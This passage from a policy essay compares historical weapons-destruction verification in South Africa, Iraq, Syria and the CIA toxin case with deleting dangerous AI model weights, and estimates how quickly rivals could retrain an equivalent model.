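UNMOVIC attributes the contrast with Iraq mainly to candour. South Africa, like Libya later, admitted its past programme and invited inspectors to verify the details, and the inspections went smoothly. But South Africa had earlier destroyed its bombs in secret, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without mentioning them, and let inspectors work for more than a year before telling them about the bombs. If candour were the whole explanation, this secrecy should have harmed the inspections more.

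The uranium balance may be at least as important. Iraq deceived both UNSCOM and the nuclear inspectors from the IAEA, but the Arms Control Association reports that UNSCOM had a much harder time accounting for Iraq's past programmes. This suggests that measurable material helps inspectors even when a government lies. The comparison is rough, though, because Iraq never completed a nuclear bomb and so had less nuclear work to account for.

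South Africa's chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, also shows that destruction without witnesses is hard to verify. Its managers said that they had dumped chemicals at sea in January 1993, and officials believed that staff had destroyed most of the documents. When police arrested Wouter Basson, the programme's head, in 1997, investigators found trunks of documents that were supposed to have been destroyed. The government gave a convincing account of its uranium but could not give one for these chemicals and documents.

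Politics mattered too. South Africa was moving towards majority rule, and few governments wanted to prolong its isolation. Iraq had recently invaded Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein had reason to keep his enemies unsure what weapons he had. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had been more afraid of Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than of the American response to his refusal to readmit inspectors. An owner who benefits from doubt about whether something was destroyed has little incentive to provide good evidence that it was.

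Two countries are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Most plausibly, the uranium balance limited how much South Africa could be hiding, while its openness after 1993 and the political mood made others willing to accept the remaining doubt. Iraq's chemical and biological programmes had neither advantage.

### Destruction in front of inspectors

Iraq also destroyed weapons under supervision, which allows a comparison within one country. By March 1994, UNSCOM's specialists had destroyed about 400,000 litres of mustard gas, nearly 83,000 litres of nerve agents and nearly 28,000 chemical munitions, according to *Chemical warfare agents destroyed, Special Commission reports* (1994). The work took a dedicated team around three years. Hardly anyone later doubted that these weapons were gone. The Project on Defense Alternatives notes that confidence was highest for items that UN inspectors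 had destroyed, removed or disabled themselves.

The inspectors could account for more than 2,000 filled bombs and about 10,000 empty ones that Iraq destroyed in front of them. They could not fully verify Iraq's claim that it had destroyed another 2,000 empty bombs without inspectors present. The government, the period and the type of weapon were the same, so the presence of witnesses probably explains most of the difference.

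Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member country declares its stocks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the declaration with what is in storage, then monitor the destruction. By July 2023, when the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical agents its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

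Syria shows the limits of this procedure, because witnesses reliably confirmed the destruction of what it showed them, but it did not show them everything it had. It joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, which the OPCW verified as destroyed. The inspectors never accepted Syria's declaration as complete. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government.

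### The toxin that the CIA kept

A leader may sincerely order destruction and wrongly believe it was carried out. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. At the time, the Army laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland stored several agents for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), including a poison extracted from shellfish. The Army destroyed most of the CIA's stock in 1970. On 20 May 1975, CIA staff found about 11 grams of the shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a little-used storeroom of about 8 by 10 feet.

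The Senate investigation published as *Intelligence Activities* (Church Committee, 1976) explains how the toxin ended up in a CIA laboratory. A middle-ranking branch chief had moved it there from Fort Detrick without telling anyone above him. He said he had decided this himself, after talking to the responsible project officer, because the toxin was so costly and difficult to isolate that destroying it made no sense. When his superior later asked him to pass on the order to destroy the CIA's materials at Fort Detrick, he did, but left out the toxin because it was no longer there.

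At about the same time, the Army was making an inventory of its agents as a first step towards destroying them. Moving the toxin to another agency took it outside that process. Five years later, staff familiar with the project believed that the Army had destroyed the whole stock, but nobody could find a record of this. The quantity was also uncertain. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge, told the Church Committee that his laboratory had accepted 5 grams, less than half of what the searchers found.

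Gordon also testified that he had never received an order to find and destroy such agents. The order failed partly through defiance, but secrecy may also have contributed. A Church Committee lawyer recalled testimony that one presidential directive was too secret to show to the CIA staff who worked on biological warfare. People also interpreted the order conveniently. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reports that they considered other poisons in the storeroom exempt because nobody meant them to be general weapons of war.

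The CIA discovered the toxin because William Colby, then its director, had repeatedly told staff to report past activities that now seemed questionable. An officer who was not directly involved in the project came forward, which led to the search. Richard Helms, the director in 1970, called the episode "an aberration". It may have been, but an organisation discovers such a case only if somebody talks or looks, so the lack of other known cases is weak evidence that none exist.

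The toxin survived because an expert valued it, unlike the smallpox vials in Maryland, which had been forgotten. The branch chief's reasoning would apply even more strongly to a frontier model, given what it costs to train. An engineer who could not bear to lose the model could copy it to a portable drive, without needing a vault or a colleague at another laboratory.

### What a developer could do differently from Iraq

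The clearest lesson is that a developer should tell outsiders before deleting anything. A developer that finds a dangerous model can isolate it, give a regulator or an agreed group of witnesses an inventory of the copies, and let them check the inventory before it deletes them. This follows UNSCOM's intended order of disclosure, verification and destruction. Announcing the model's existence may attract thieves and investigators. However, by destroying weapons without witnesses in 1991, Iraq avoided perhaps a year of awkward inspections but faced more than a decade of suspicion.

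The developer also needs to keep its records when it destroys the model. Iraq's loss of the R-400 list did more lasting damage to its case than the missing bombs, because without the list nobody could say what a complete set of debris would look like. South Africa kept the records of how much uranium its plant had produced, but destroyed the drawings that showed how to build a bomb. The developer should likewise keep its copy register, access logs, file hashes and erasure records. It can treat training code and detailed recipes separately, since these might help someone build the model again.

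The records should include the process of destruction as well as the result: who gave the order, who received it, which devices they erased, how they erased them, and who witnessed it. Everyone who might hold a copy should get a written order that explicitly covers checkpoints, altered versions and anything already moved elsewhere. The CIA case suggests adding a period in which staff can hand in forgotten or forbidden copies without punishment. Some people will still keep quiet, but an amnesty gives an engineer who took a copy an easier option than hiding it.

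If a stray copy of the weights turns up later, the developer should report it at once. People will see an old checkpoint on a forgotten server as an honest mistake if the developer has been accurate about everything else, but as concealment if the developer has already had to correct several false statements.

Outsiders who can't confirm what happened in the past can watch for new activity instead. UNMOVIC reports that Iraq pursued banned missile work after 1998, while inspectors were absent, and that earlier projects had stopped once regular monitoring was fully working. The continued monitoring that Barnett recommends after a deletion could likewise make a hidden model harder to use.

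### Why weights have no uranium balance

The method that did most for South Africa is not available to a developer. Inspectors account for nuclear material with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + production − recorded removals − closing stock.

If a store begins the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20, ships out 30 and ends with 85, then 5 kilograms are missing. This calculation works because uranium can't be in two places at once, and because making more requires ore, a plant and time. Someone can copy a file of weights quickly, without raw materials or a plant, and the original stays where it was, so this kind of accounting can't reveal a secret copy.

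Computing time is the closest substitute, but it helps account only for training. Suppose a cluster of 20,000 processors runs for 100 days, which is 48 million processor-hours, and the developer's declared work accounts for 46 million. The developer might have used the missing 2 million hours to train a small undeclared model, but that is less than 1 per cent of what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. Inspectors could therefore set a rough upper limit on secret training. They would learn nothing about secret copies, because sending a 1-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 13 minutes and needs no AI processors.

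A properly overwritten disk also contains no trace of the model that was on it. By contrast, twelve years after Iraq blew up its bombs, a laboratory could still find traces of anthrax in the remains and evidence that somebody had neutralised it. Inspectors can count burned drives and match any serial numbers that survive, but they can't tell from the remains whether the drives held a frontier model. They have to identify the model before it is destroyed, so a developer that destroys it without them permanently loses the chance to have it identified.

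Iraq's nearest equivalent to model weights was its seed stock, the small collection of microbes from which it grew its biological agents. Iraq said it had killed these with steam by the end of 1990, but UNMOVIC could not verify this because there were no records or other evidence. One surviving vial would have been enough to start again, just as one surviving file is enough to restore a model. But growing anthrax in quantity also takes fermenters and tonnes of nutrients, and Iraq's purchases of these exposed the programme. Running a hidden model takes only a small cluster of processors, which would attract far less attention.

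## How long deletion keeps the danger away

Deleting a model's weights removes its abilities only until someone trains an equivalent model. The developer could usually do that within months. A rival might need a few months to a couple of years. A group with little money would have to wait until somebody published an equivalent or training became far cheaper.

### What is left after the weights have gone

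A developer that has erased every copy of the weights still has the code and data that produced them, a record of the settings it used, and staff who remember what went wrong during training. Outsiders may have its published papers and saved answers from the model. Safety researchers use most of these things too, so destroying them would hinder their work.

| What survives | How it helps someone rebuild the model | What the developer could do | Cost to safety research |
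|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies most of what the model learned | Delete any collection behind the dangerous ability and seal the rest | Researchers can't easily trace where the ability came from |
| Training code | Runs again with few changes | Keep it, because the company's other models need it | None |
| Record of the training run | Saves repeating failed experiments | Encrypt it and split the key | Researchers need the key holders' consent to reproduce the fault |
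| Saved answers | Can train an imitation | Delete all but reviewed test transcripts | Researchers have fewer examples of the behaviour |
| Staff knowledge | Fills gaps in the written record | Rely on confidentiality agreements | Staff can't warn other companies in detail |
| Published results | Help rivals as well as the developer | Hold back new papers | Outsiders can't check the company's claims |

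A legal hold may cover several of these items, and the developer would then have to seal them instead of deleting them.

The data are probably the most important thing to seal. Epoch AI's opinion essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may explain most of the recent gains in training efficiency. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks on which models practise. If a dangerous ability came from a special collection, such as papers on pathogens, the developer can delete that collection with little harm to its other research. But if it emerged from general text and code, there is no such collection, and few companies would destroy all their training data.

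Saved answers from a deleted model could help someone imitate it with less computing through distillation, which trains a new model on an old one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example that the essay describes, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with only 3 per cent of the computing used to train the teacher. At that ratio, imitating a $500 million model would cost $15 million, but one small language model is weak evidence about frontier models.

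Deletion limits distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, because nobody can put new questions to a deleted model. If the company never released the model and also erases its stored answers, imitators have none to copy. They could still distil weaker models, but Epoch AI points out that distillation mainly makes existing abilities cheaper and doesn't by itself give a developer more advanced ones.

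### How soon the developer could retrain

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million processor-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 processors. A developer that kept everything except the weights could therefore have a similar model within three or four months. It could finish sooner by starting from a base model or an early checkpoint, if it had also kept one.

Retraining would also cost the developer much less than developing the model did, since final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A rival without the knowledge gained from the rest of that computing might have to spend up to ten times as much as the developer would on retraining, though it could spend less by learning from published papers and from people who change jobs.

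How long the developer itself waits before retraining therefore depends mostly on its own decisions, or on rules that bind it. Anthropic's old policy included a ban on retraining. Without such a ban, a developer that changed its mind would lose only the money and time spent on one training run.

### How fast the cost of training falls

The price of that training run falls every year, because developers find better algorithms and data and so need less computing to reach the same test scores. For years the usual estimate was that the requirement fell threefold a year. More recent estimates are higher:

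- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper with Epoch AI co-authors, has a central estimate of sixfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 across different families of models. A cruder method, which compares models directly, gave a median of about 10 and a range of 2 to 400. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable".
- The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess includes the later stages of training, which most other estimates cover poorly.
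- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured a fall of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with a range of 2 to 200.

MIRI based its figures on a series of test scores. For each score, it found the models that had reached it with less computing than any earlier model, then measured how quickly the computing fell over time. The median rate gives 16, and an average weighted toward the scores MIRI thought most informative gives about 60.

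A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method's detailed results ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000 times a year, and that a couple of inefficient models might be driving the result. The author reran the analysis without those models and got 16 and 44 times a year, and the commenter withdrew the objection about them. The commenter still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to well-known tests. But when asked for a forecast, the commenter predicted that the computing needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The two sides therefore disagreed less than their argument suggested, and both put the rate well above 3 times a year.

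If training a model costs C today and the cost falls by a factor of k each year, the cost after t years is

C / k<sup>t</sup>.

If the cost of a training run falls by a factor of three each year, a $500 million run will cost $500 million / 27, or about $18.5 million, after three years. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, along with the time until the run costs $5 million, which is ln(100) / ln(k) years, where k is the factor by which the cost falls each year.

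| Yearly fall | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 3 years | Time until it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | $250 million | $62.5 million | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (older estimate) | $167 million | $18.5 million | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (Epoch AI's central estimate) | $83 million | $2.3 million | 2.6 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI essay) | $50 million | $500,000 | 2.0 years |
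| 20 times (MIRI) | $25 million | $62,500 | 1.5 years |

Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year as it did the year before. Combined with the threefold rate, that would reduce the cost after three years from $18.5 million to about $8.4 million.

The higher rates are much less believable over three years than over one. At 50 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the run would cost $4,000 after three years, which is not a realistic forecast. The table also covers only the final run, and a newcomer would have to pay for staff and failed experiments too.

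The measured rates may also be too high for a model deleted before release. They describe how quickly developers caught up with public models, whose outputs they could often copy and whose methods sometimes leaked. An unreleased model gives them much less help. The lower half of the table is therefore a better guide for a model that others could already use, and the upper half for one that stayed secret.

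### When a rival would get there anyway

Someone who can't afford to train a dangerous model may not need to, because another company may publish the weights of an equivalent one. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's leading open model. The average gap was six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

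Four months is probably an underestimate of how long open models would take to match a dangerous model. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't prepare for, and companies sometimes keep their most capable models out of public comparisons. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as long as public tests suggested, which would make it about eight months. The gap also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October 2026.

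The time rivals take to catch up also varies widely from one advance to another. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek published the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI introduced o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering. Deletion would keep the danger away longest if the model's abilities came from something that rivals could not quickly work out.

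After a deletion, the open-weight lag starts when another closed model reaches the same level, which may be much later. Suppose a developer deletes a model in February and a rival's closed model matches it in June. With a lag of four to eight months, an equivalent that anyone could download would appear between October and the following February. Deletion would have kept the ability from rival companies for four months, and from people who can only use published weights for eight to twelve months.

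A public announcement might shorten these times. MIRI's post describes a proof-of-concept effect, in which rivals try harder once they know a result is possible. A developer that needs outside witnesses must tell them what the model can do, but it can keep the method and the size of the training run confidential.

### Whether know-how can fade

The estimates above assume that know-how survives a deletion. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that know-how may not always survive. They think that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't fully write down, as with riding a bicycle. If design stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the remaining drawings would not be enough, and a government that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent part of the technology,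 so the world could "uninvent" the bomb in this limited sense.

MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article, describes how badly physicists underestimated the work at Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was clear by early 1943, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The staff had needed to learn how to cast plutonium, mould high explosives without cracks and carry out dozens of tasks that nobody had expected to be difficult.

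MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said their programs left out major pieces of physics, even on the fastest computers. They thought a prediction was "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the explosive power measured in a test, and they relied on judgement gained from many such tests.

A shortage of skilled people was one reason Iraq's nuclear programme still had no bomb after about 15 years, despite an ample budget, a thorough collection of published research, relevant computer programs and much of the equipment it needed. The case doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skills, because Israel had also bombed the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium.

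Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large training runs need talented researchers, so enough compute doesn't guarantee a powerful model. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A researcher who can tell in advance which ones will work at large scale saves a company a lot of money, but may not be able to explain how they can tell.

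This knowledge is unlikely to fade soon enough to make the effect of a deletion last much longer. Two generations is about 50 years, while AI developers catch up with one another in months. Skills also decay only if people stop using them, and the staff who trained a deleted model would normally go on to train the next one. MacKenzie acknowledges a similar problem with nuclear weapons, because engineers at civilian nuclear power plants keep using some of the relevant skills. The commercial AI industry would keep the skills needed to rebuild a deleted model in use on a much larger scale.

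Well-documented training code weakens the argument further. A technician with a bomb design still has to learn to cast plutonium by trial and error, but training code performs most of the work it describes. Anyone with the code, data and a similar cluster could therefore repeat much of the process without understanding it. They would still need engineers to deal with hardware failures and unstable training, but that is a much smaller gap than Iraq faced. A rival without the code would depend far more on experienced staff.

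AI systems that can do research might remove the need for human tacit knowledge. A system that helped train the deleted model might have learned some of the necessary skills, and the company could make as many copies of it as its computers could run. Barnett expects that such systems would make restrictions on human researchers far less effective.

How much automated researchers would speed up the return of a deleted model depends on what limits progress. Economists and AI researchers describe this with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research ever done multiplies training efficiency by 2<sup>r</sup>. Automated research could keep accelerating if r is above 1, but the acceleration would die out if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. The Epoch AI essay concludes that a shortage of computing power for large experiments will probably prevent runaway acceleration,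 though it calls the evidence shaky. If that is correct, limits on computing power would still delay a rival whose researchers were mostly machines.

### When deletion is futile and when it buys time

Deletion achieves little if a rival already has an equally dangerous model, or soon will, and either publishes the weights or guards them badly. Suppose that thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the developer's copy. If an equivalent becomes freely available after four months, deletion removes only about a 0.3 per cent chance of theft before then. If nobody else catches up for three years, it removes about a 3 per cent chance. The developer might reasonably decide that the smaller benefit doesn't justify losing a $500 million model and the chance to study it. In the four-month case, r in the decision formula given earlier, the chance that the same harm would happen anyway,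 is close to 1.

Even a few months' delay can matter if the weights are poorly guarded. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft, the chance over four months is about 3.4 per cent, higher than in the three-year example above. Stealing the weights is also by far the easiest way for a weak group to obtain a dangerous model. A criminal gang with $5 million could buy enough processors to run one today, but by the estimates in the table it would have to wait one and a half to nearly seven years before it could train one. Deletion therefore protects against such groups until someone publishes an equivalent model, even if several large companies could rebuild the deleted one.

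The benefit of a delay depends on what people do with it, because the danger returns unchanged if nobody prepares. A developer that has built a model with exceptional hacking skills could run it in isolation to find serious software vulnerabilities, report them to the companies responsible, and then delete the model. Those companies would have until the next such model appeared to fix their software. If the deleted model could help design a pathogen, a few months would be enough to tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but probably not to develop a vaccine.

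Deletion delays the danger longest when other developers also stop. Barnett describes an international arrangement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters into monitored data centres and restrict research that undermines the limit. This would delay both the developer from retraining its model and rivals from independently building a comparable one. Barnett thinks the pause would need some research restrictions to last more than a few months.

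Deletion would have to be backed by limits on training, because training an equivalent model takes less computing each year. Suppose governments ban any run that uses more than a tenth of the computing used to train the deleted model. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, someone could legally train an equivalent after about 2.1 years. If it falls twentyfold a year, they could do so after about nine months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research that reduces the computing needed.

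A limit on training might itself slow that research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which the Epoch AI essay discusses, compared modern language models with an older design and found the modern design 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If many innovations only help in large runs, part of the measured progress comes from the growth of the runs, and progress would slow if the runs stopped growing. The paper's largest experiments were about 100,000 times smaller than the runs to which it extrapolated, so governments shouldn't rely on this effect.

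Research restrictions would be hard to enforce. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which would fail if they moved to countries that refused to take part. The number of people who can significantly advance the field is still fairly small, so a government might struggle to recruit them for a secret programme unnoticed. Some tacit knowledge might also fade during a long pause, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expect with nuclear weapons. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats that loss as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons. For AI, that would mean breaking up the training teams and using their clusters for other work.

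During such a pause, the sealed data and training records would be the quickest way to recover the deleted model, so governments would have to agree at the start who holds the keys and whether to destroy the records before the pause ends.
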